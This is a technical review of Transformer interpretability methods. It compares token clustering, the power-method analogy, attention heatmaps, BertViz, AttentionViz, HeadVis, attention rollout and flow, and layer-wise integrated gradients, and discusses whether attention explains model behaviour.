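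Clusters formed in every text and often persisted over several layers. For ALBERT-base on the Wikipedia article, the post reports 57 mergers and about 287 clusters, which lasted about five layers on average. The algorithm counted even two similar tokens as a cluster. The post describes most of the stable clusters as "semantic", but it uses this label for any cluster whose tokens are not copies of one another. It does not compare the clusters with phrases or sentences marked by people.

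The depth at which clusters first became stable varied little between texts in GPT-2 but more in BERT. In GPT-2, the weights seem to set this depth whatever the text contains, since a process that depended on the text's phrases would probably vary more.

### Trained and random weights

The two posts disagree about what happens without training. The first reports that an untrained ALBERT does not form clusters and concludes that models learn to form them. The second, which uses largely the same texts and measures, reports that models with random weights collapse almost at once. In GPT-2 large with random weights, most pairs of tokens had a similarity above 0.9 by layer 5, while the trained version kept its tokens much further apart. On this account, training counteracts the architecture's tendency to pull tokens together.

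The size of the random weights may explain the disagreement. The second post scaled them to match the trained weights, while the first describes its control only as randomly initialised. Randomly initialised weights are usually small, and in the two-token table most of the difference remains after 12 layers when the factor is small. Running both controls with the same code would settle the question.

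The second post also found about 50 clusters, containing roughly half of the tokens, in every trained model, and fewer in the models with random weights. If deeper layers joined words into phrases and phrases into sentences, and the vectors within each unit became alike, the number of clusters in trained models should fall steadily with depth. Neither post reports such a fall in normal operation. But this test is indirect, because two words can belong to the same phrase without having similar vectors.

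The posts' effective ranks differ too. The first gives a minimum of about 1.6 for GPT-2 small and 5.5 for GPT-2 large, while the second gives about 250 for most models. An attention sink could explain the difference. GPT-2's first token has an unusually long vector, which dominates the singular values unless every vector is first scaled to the same length. For example, 101 perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an effective rank of 101. Making one of them 100 times longer, without changing its direction, lowers the effective rank to 20. The first post gives ranks both with and without this scaling, but doesn't specify which version its minimum values use.

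The second post found lower Fiedler values for attention in trained models than in random ones, which means that the trained models' attention is easier to divide into groups. The causal mask cannot explain this difference, since the trained and random versions of GPT-2 have the same mask, but a learned preference for nearby tokens would have the same effect. From about layer 7 of GPT-2 large, almost 90% of the attention went to tokens outside the clusters, which could again be due to an attention sink.

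### The power method

If tokens move closer together from layer to layer, the weights should determine where they end up. Li and Altafini (2026), in *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method*, compare a Transformer layer to a step of the power method, a standard way of finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix. The method multiplies a vector by the matrix, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. If the eigenvalues are 2 and 1, the component along the first eigenvector doubles relative to the other at each step, so if the two start equal, the first is 32 times as large after five steps.

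The matrix in the analogy is F, the sum of the OV matrices of all the heads in a layer. If all tokens had the same vector x, every head would average identical vectors, whatever its attention map, and the layer would add Fx. Layer normalisation then does the rescaling. Differences between tokens disturb this process, but less so as the tokens become more alike.

Li and Altafini prove that tokens already close to the leading eigenvector of F converge to it or to its negative if attention is unmasked, every layer has the same weights, and F is symmetric with a largest eigenvalue that is positive and clearly separate from the rest. Real OV matrices are generally not symmetric, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

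ALBERT is the natural test because its layers share their weights. In ALBERT-base, the two leading eigenvalues of F are 3.86 and 3.77. With the residual connection, one layer multiplies the two components by about 4.86 and 4.77, so the ratio of the first to the second grows by less than 2%. The ratio grows by about 25% over 12 layers and roughly triples over 60. This fits Li and Altafini's observation that tokens often lay between the two eigenvectors after the normal 12 layers and typically aligned with the leading one after 60. In the two largest versions of ALBERT, the leading eigenvalues are complex, so tokens should rotate within a plane instead of settling on one direction.

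In BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, each layer has its own F and its own leading eigenvector. Token vectors aligned slightly with that layer's leading eigenvector in nearly every layer, but the alignment did not grow with depth. The leading eigenvector of the product of all the layers' matrices did not predict the tokens' direction either.

These experiments left out the feed-forward layers, simplified the normalisation and started from random vectors instead of text. When the missing parts were included, the alignment became weaker in all the models. The analogy helps explain what attention layers tend to do on their own, but it does not explain how words form phrases, because F and its eigenvectors are the same for every text.

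### Whether the depth patterns agree

In the first layer, Kamoda and colleagues found attention to nearby tokens in GPT-2, while Halevi and colleagues found similarities over long distances in BERT. Both patterns can occur in the same layer of one model, because the two studies measure different things. If a head attends mostly to the current token and its neighbours, two distant copies of "airport" can still have similar outputs, because each copy passes on much the same content.

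The short distances in BERT's middle layers are probably real, but they are more direct evidence of attention to neighbouring words than of phrases. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* provides better evidence of phrases, reporting that GPT-2's attention matches grammatical dependencies most closely in its middle layers. The sentence pattern in BERT's last layers could come from distance and punctuation. The lower rank of the attention scores in BERT's later layers is equally ambiguous, since a shared preference for special tokens at fixed positions would also lower it.

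The architecture itself causes token vectors to drift towards one another, so larger linguistic units are not needed to explain the drift. Training appears to limit it. Mechanistic evidence supports only one of the three steps in the expected progression, the joining of word pieces, and that evidence comes from one small model.

A direct test would apply the distance controls described for the graph Laplacian to every layer, using texts with marked words, phrases and sentences. If earlier layers capture smaller units and later layers capture larger ones, the preference for pairs of tokens inside the same unit should peak first for words, then for phrases and last for sentences.

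## Comparison with heatmaps, BertViz, attention rollout and newer tools

Most people who want to see what a Transformer attends to draw the attention map or use a tool that combines many maps. Eigenvalue analysis requires more mathematics, so it is only worth doing if it shows something about a text that these methods don't show.

### Heatmaps and BertViz

In a heatmap, darker cells mark larger attention weights, so a head that attends to the previous token shows up as a diagonal stripe and an attention sink as a vertical one. Heatmaps can also show phrases. For the earlier text "old men sleep late young dogs run fast", a heatmap of the link strengths has four dark blocks, one per phrase, inside two paler blocks, one per sentence, so the hierarchy is visible without eigenvalues. But the blocks break up when other words separate the parts of a phrase, as in "picked the old phone up", where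 the Laplacian can still group "picked" with "up".

The number of maps is a bigger obstacle. BERT-large produces 384 for every text, as Vig (2019) points out in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*. The paper presents BertViz, a tool with three views.

The attention-head view lists the tokens in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Thicker lines mean larger weights, and colours distinguish the heads. Vig used this view to find a GPT-2 head that seems to connect pronouns to people by gender. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", the head links "She" strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor".

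BertViz's model view shows a thumbnail of each head's attention in a grid arranged by layer and head. This helps users find heads with distinctive patterns, such as the cross-hatching in BERT heads that attend between two sentences.

For a chosen token, BertViz's neuron view shows the entries of its query vector, the entries of each key vector, and their products, which add up to the attention score before division by √d. In one GPT-2 head whose attention fades with distance, Vig found that nearly all tokens had very similar queries and that a few entries produced most of the fading.

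The neuron view splits an attention score into a sum of terms, as the singular value decomposition of the QK matrix does, but along different axes. Suppose a query and a key are both (3, 4). Their products are 9 and 16, which suggests that both neurons contribute to the score. Rotating all queries and keys by the same angle can turn both vectors into (5, 0), with products of 25 and 0. In a model without rotary embeddings, this rotation changes no attention score, so the split between neurons is partly arbitrary. The decomposition has the advantage that its singular vectors stay the same, because the rotation doesn't change the QK matrix.

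### Counting links over a corpus

Patterns in a few sentences can mislead, so Vig and Belinkov measured GPT-2 small's attention on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. They left out attention to the first token, which received 57% of all attention on average and over 97% in some heads.

Their main measure, dependency alignment, is the share of the remaining attention that connects two words in a grammatical dependency, such as a verb and its subject. Alignment peaked in the middle layers, while attention covered the longest distances in the deepest ones. The five heads that focused most on determiners, such as "the", were all in the first four layers, and the five that focused most on proper nouns were all in the last three.

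These averages suggest a progression with depth, but high alignment doesn't necessarily mean that a head tracks syntax. L4H11, the head with the highest alignment (0.42), attends almost entirely to the previous token. In this corpus, a token has a 42% chance of being in a dependency with the token before it, so always attending to the previous token, whatever the words, would score the same. Distance might also explain part of the low alignment in the deepest layers, since the average dependency spans only 3.89 tokens.

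This kind of counting requires text with marked grammar but no decomposition, and it tests a definite claim about language.

### AttentionViz

BertViz shows one text at a time. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, instead plot the queries and keys of one head from many texts as points in a single picture. The idea relies on the identity

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q · k

If all queries have the same length and all keys have the same length, the closest query-key pairs have the highest attention scores. Real vectors differ in length, so this holds only approximately.

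Queries and keys can also form two separate clouds, which makes them hard to compare. Yeh and colleagues move the clouds together by adding the same vector v to every key. This adds the same amount, q · v, to every score in a row, so the attention weights don't change.

AttentionViz offers three methods for plotting 64-dimensional vectors in two or three dimensions, including principal component analysis. The axes in principal component analysis are the leading eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, so the tool already uses a form of eigenvalue analysis. These eigenvectors describe directions in which queries and keys vary, but they don't group the tokens of a sentence into phrases. The clusters in the plot are sets of words that a head treats alike, as in the word maps from correspondence analysis. The plot also leaves out the value vectors.

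### HeadVis

Researchers can also use HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, to study heads over a broad collection of texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical investigation of Claude Haiku 3.5. The researcher picks a head with an extreme value on some measure, reads the texts in which its attention is strongest, and looks for the features that explain a particular link between tokens. This last step involves writing the attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, much as Kamath and colleagues had done for individual texts.

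An attention map can show that one head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem, but not why. The reason is in the strongest pair of features, which matches an "ea" sound near the end of the current line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound.

HeadVis also applies principal component analysis to each head's queries, keys and outputs. In one early head, this analysis separated three unrelated behaviours: joining the two tokens of a year such as 1776, joining the pieces of long words, and attending from one line break to an earlier one. In a later head, which helps to select the answer to a multiple-choice question, the points formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues use such plots to generate hypotheses, because the directions with the most variance do not necessarily affect the attention score. The same caution applies to any method that keeps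 only the largest eigenvalues. A correct description of a head can also be incomplete. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the early head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

Their study of a third head shows the value of controlled texts. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities and claiming that all of them are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Before the head's weights are applied, a country's vector has an average cosine similarity of 0.17 with the vectors of its own cities. Between the country's query and those cities' keys, the average is −0.47. This resembles the reversal in L1H5, the GPT-2 head that avoids the current word, which an earlier analysis traced to negative eigenvalues. Luger and colleagues found the reversal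 in the third head by comparing vectors, and nobody seems to have computed that head's eigenvalues.

The tool is no longer limited to Anthropic's models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announces a version on the website Neuronpedia that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Anthropic's public code, *headvis*, is a reference implementation that the company does not maintain.

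### Attention rollout

The methods so far treat each layer's attention separately, but in deeper layers the vector at a token's position contains information from other tokens. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, is meant to trace this information back to the input tokens.

It first averages the heads in each layer. To account for the residual connection, it then averages the map with the identity matrix, as if half of each token's new vector came from its old one:

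B = ½A + ½I

The rollout of L layers is the product B_L … B₂B₁. Each row still sums to 1.

Suppose an unmasked model with two layers reads "old men sleep". In the first layer, "men" attends mainly to "old", and in the second, "sleep" attends mainly to "men". Each cell below lists the weights for "old", "men" and "sleep" in that order:

| Attending token | Layer 1 map | Layer 2 map | Rollout of both layers |
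|---|---|---|---|
| "old" | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.09 |
| "men" | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.41, 0.50, 0.09 |
| "sleep" | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.23, 0.25, 0.52 |

Averaging with the identity turns the second-layer row for "sleep" into (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). In the first layer, the weights that "old", "men" and "sleep" give to "old" become 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05. The rollout weight from "sleep" to "old" is therefore

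0.05 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.23

"Sleep" gives "old" a weight of only 0.1 in each layer, but rollout gives it 0.23, mostly through "men". The weight for "men" falls from 0.8 in the second layer to 0.25 in the rollout, partly because much of the vector at that position now comes from "old".

Attention flow, the second method in the same study, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from a token in the last layer to each original token. A path can carry only as much as its smallest weight, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. From "sleep" to "old", the three paths can carry 0.05, 0.4 and 0.05, for a total of 0.5. The totals from "sleep" to "men" and to "sleep" itself are 0.5 and 0.65. Rescaled to sum to 1, the three flows are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.39, which are more even than the rollout values.

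Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small unmasked Transformer with six layers that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer moved. The average rank correlations with this importance were:

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
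| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Attention rollout and attention flow are both much better than raw attention in the upper layers. But raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as either method in the last layer, so they mainly correct a problem that grows with depth. In a DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews by sentiment, the correlations between the last layer's weights and a gradient-based measure of importance were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

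Flow also takes far more computation than rollout. For a model with d layers and a text of n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema report that computation grows in proportion to dn² for rollout and d²n⁴ for flow. With 12 layers and 128 tokens, the second figure is about 200,000 times the first. *AtMan* (2023), which explains predictions by manipulating attention, rules out flow for large language models.

### Rollout, eigenvalues and the causal mask

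Rollout has a close mathematical link to the eigenvalues of a single map. If every layer had the same map A, the rollout would have the same eigenvectors as A, and each eigenvalue λ would become

((1 + λ)/2)ᴸ

After 12 layers, an eigenvalue of 0.4 shrinks to 0.014, while the eigenvalue 1 stays at 1. If λ = 1 is the only eigenvalue with absolute value 1, all rows approach the stationary vector that TokenRank also uses.

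Real layers have different maps, but Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure the same effect for any rollout with κ, which is half the largest total difference between two rows. If κ is small, every row is close to the average row. In the example, κ falls from 0.85 after one layer to 0.60 after two. A rollout with nearly identical rows can rank tokens by importance, but it shows little about which words are linked, so it is a poor starting point for finding phrases.

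With a causal mask, each layer's attention matrix is lower triangular, and so is the product of these matrices. The eigenvalues of a masked rollout are therefore products of the layers' diagonal entries and contain no separate information about word pairs. The mask also biases the rollout weights towards early tokens. If every layer spreads its attention evenly over the visible tokens in a four-token text, the rollout from the last token gives 12.5% to the first after one layer and about 92% after 12. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can see.

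*AtMan* applied rollout to a GPT-style model without describing such a correction. On images, the highest weights appeared at the last two patches, possibly because of the mask, so the distortion doesn't always shift weight towards the start. On a question-answering task, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan. Rollout also gives the same explanation for every possible answer, because it doesn't use the model's output.

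### Layer-wise integrated gradients

Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) includes both by applying integrated gradients to each layer. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a baseline input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each part of the input at each step. The contributions sum exactly to the change in the output.

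The contribution assigned to each input depends heavily on the baseline. For example, the function f(x, y) = xy has the value 6 at the point (2, 3). With a baseline of (0, 0), the method assigns x and y a contribution of 3 each. With a baseline of (2, 0), it assigns 0 to x and 6 to y, because x is the same at the baseline and the point.

Suzuki and colleagues measured how much each token's vector contributed to every token's next vector in BERT-base, both for whole layers and separately for the attention and feed-forward parts. They used 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated text. When they used the receiving token's vector as the baseline, multiplying the contributions of the two parts gave results fairly close to those for the whole layer, with an average distance of 0.214.

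Suzuki and colleagues also plotted the contributions for one sentence about a firm's falling profit. In the first layer, contributions came mostly from neighbouring tokens. Around layer 4, the distant words "a decline of 19%" contributed increasingly to "The firm's drop in net", and in the last layers the contributions were more uniform. This looks like the hoped-for progression from phrases to whole sentences, but it is only one example, and they say they have not quantified the pattern. The contributions could also have become more uniform because the token vectors had become more alike.

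### The methods side by side

The last three rows of the table are eigenvalue methods in the broad sense.

| Method | Input | Word pairs visible? | Groups visible? | Direction kept? | Layers | Cost | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | One text | Yes | As blocks, if contiguous | Yes | One map at a time | Very low | None |
| BertViz | One text | Yes | By eye | Yes | All maps side by side | Very low | None |
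| AttentionViz | Many texts | As nearby points | Words treated alike | Yes | Heads side by side | Moderate | None |
| Rollout | One text | Yes, until rows become alike | No | Yes | Multiplied | Low | None |
| Attention flow | One text | Yes | No | Yes | Joined in a network | Very high | None |
| Layer-wise integrated gradients | One text | Yes | No | Yes | One layer at a time | High | Partial: sensitivity of the real layer |
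| HeadVis | Many texts and trained features | Yes | Types of link | Yes | One head, with links to earlier heads | High to prepare | From edited texts |
| Eigenvalues of one attention map | One text | No | No | No | One map at a time | Low | None |
| Laplacian eigenvectors | One text | No | Yes | No | Usually one graph per layer | Moderate | None |
| Singular vectors of the QK matrix | Weights; a text for actual scores | As sums of components | No | Yes | One head at a time | Low | Only with interventions |

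Only the Laplacian produces explicit groups of tokens within a text, but these groups don't show which words are paired or the direction of attention between them. It therefore works best alongside a heatmap or BertViz, which can show the links behind each group. The eigenvalues of a single attention map have no comparable advantage for reading a text.

### Is attention an explanation?

All methods that start from attention weights face the objection that the weights may not explain what a model does. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued this in *Attention is not Explanation*. According to the review *In Transformer We Trust* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention agrees with other measures of importance and whether very different attention leads to a different output. They found that both conditions often fail. For a significant number of texts, they found alternative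 weights that differed greatly from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged.

For example, suppose three tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attention weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) both give the output (0.8, 0.2), although their heatmaps would suggest that the head relies on different words.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text. Finding such weights doesn't show that a trained model could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original model while attending as differently as possible.

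Later work found limits to this test too. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the test failed to produce different attention on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another, which suggests that attention is harder to replace in some tasks. But *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that requiring a model to repeat even the original's mistakes severely limits the search, so a failure to find an alternative is weak evidence. When the search succeeds, it is still unclear whether the new attention is misleading or a second reasonable explanation.

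In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) raise a newer objection to labelling attention maps with the input words, because they doubt that a position in a deep layer still represents its original word. By the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a token's vector and its original embedding had dropped substantially. They also shuffled token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the maps still looked linguistically structured.

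The second result is a strong reason to doubt judgments of maps made by eye, although the paper gives no numbers for how structured the maps looked. The first result is less decisive, because a layer that rotated every vector by 90 degrees would reduce the cosine similarity with the original embeddings to zero but leave each word fully identifiable. Mondal and Jagtap also describe earlier work in which models trained to fill in hidden words, like BERT, partly lose the identity of tokens in early layers and reconstruct it in the last ones.

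HeadVis gives a more concrete example, from a text about a trip to Zambia. One head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a", because an earlier head wrote Zambian features into the vector for "a" and the later head responds to them. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Grouping "Ivory" with "a" would match the attention map, but the two words make no sense as a phrase.

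### Which objections carry over to eigenvalue analysis

A complete decomposition can rebuild the attention map exactly, so it contains the same information as the map. It doesn't show whether two tokens have identical value vectors, or whether the vector for "a" contains information about Zambia. Dropping the small components only removes information. The objections above therefore apply to the eigenvectors of one map, to TokenRank and to Laplacian clusters as much as to heatmaps. A clean set of clusters may be more misleading than a heatmap, because it leaves out the odd links that would make a reader suspicious.

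Analysing the weights avoids some of these problems. For example, the OV matrix can show that two attended words have the same effect. But translating its directions into words still depends on how the model represents words at that layer, so the doubt about token identity remains.

A single head may also be too small a unit of analysis. Jermyn and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in which each feature could use several heads. When they limited each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. But Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example of one behaviour spread over several heads in a real language model.

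Interventions instead test what changes when we alter part of the model or its input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the move from visualising heads to intervening on them as a paradigm shift. Eigenvalue methods can be part of an intervention study, as in the sparse decomposition by Franco and colleagues, where the decomposition narrows down what to remove and the intervention provides the causal evidence.

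### A direct comparison

No published study seems to have compared eigenvalue analysis with these tools on the same natural-language texts. The closest is a rollout study by Biccari and colleagues, which used Transformers to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, with one token per measurement. They compared rollout's ranking of the measurements with rankings from principal component analysis of the input data and from an approximation to SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. The rankings agreed on some of the top measurements but only weakly overall. The principal components came from the data, not from attention, so the study provides little evidence about decomposing attention maps.

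The Penn Treebank sentences that Suzuki and colleagues used would suit a direct test, because linguists have marked the phrases in them. For every layer of BERT and of a GPT-style model, a researcher could compute three matrices: the averaged attention map, the rollout up to that layer, and the contributions from integrated gradients. The researcher could then divide each matrix into phrases, either with the Laplacian or by splitting the sentence where neighbouring rows differ most.

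This design separates the effect of the decomposition from the effect of the choice of matrix. If the Laplacian finds more of the marked phrases in all three matrices, the eigenvectors are useful. If integrated gradients do better with both ways of dividing the sentence, the choice of matrix matters more than the decomposition. The test also needs the controls described earlier for the Laplacian, especially the distance-only graphs and the phrases with gaps.

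A second part would test for causal effects by replacing one word with an unknown-word marker and measuring how much the final vectors of the other words change. If the groups reflect how the model works, the vectors of words in the replaced word's group should change more than those of equally distant words outside it.

The last part would test how well people can read the displays, since these tools exist to help people understand a model. Volunteers could mark the phrases they see in a heatmap, in BertViz or in a text coloured by its Laplacian eigenvectors. Nonsense labels would replace the words so that volunteers can't rely on their knowledge of grammar. Some of the displays should come from sentences whose words have been shuffled. If volunteers mark as many phrases in those as in displays of the original sentences, the display itself is producing the appearance of structure.
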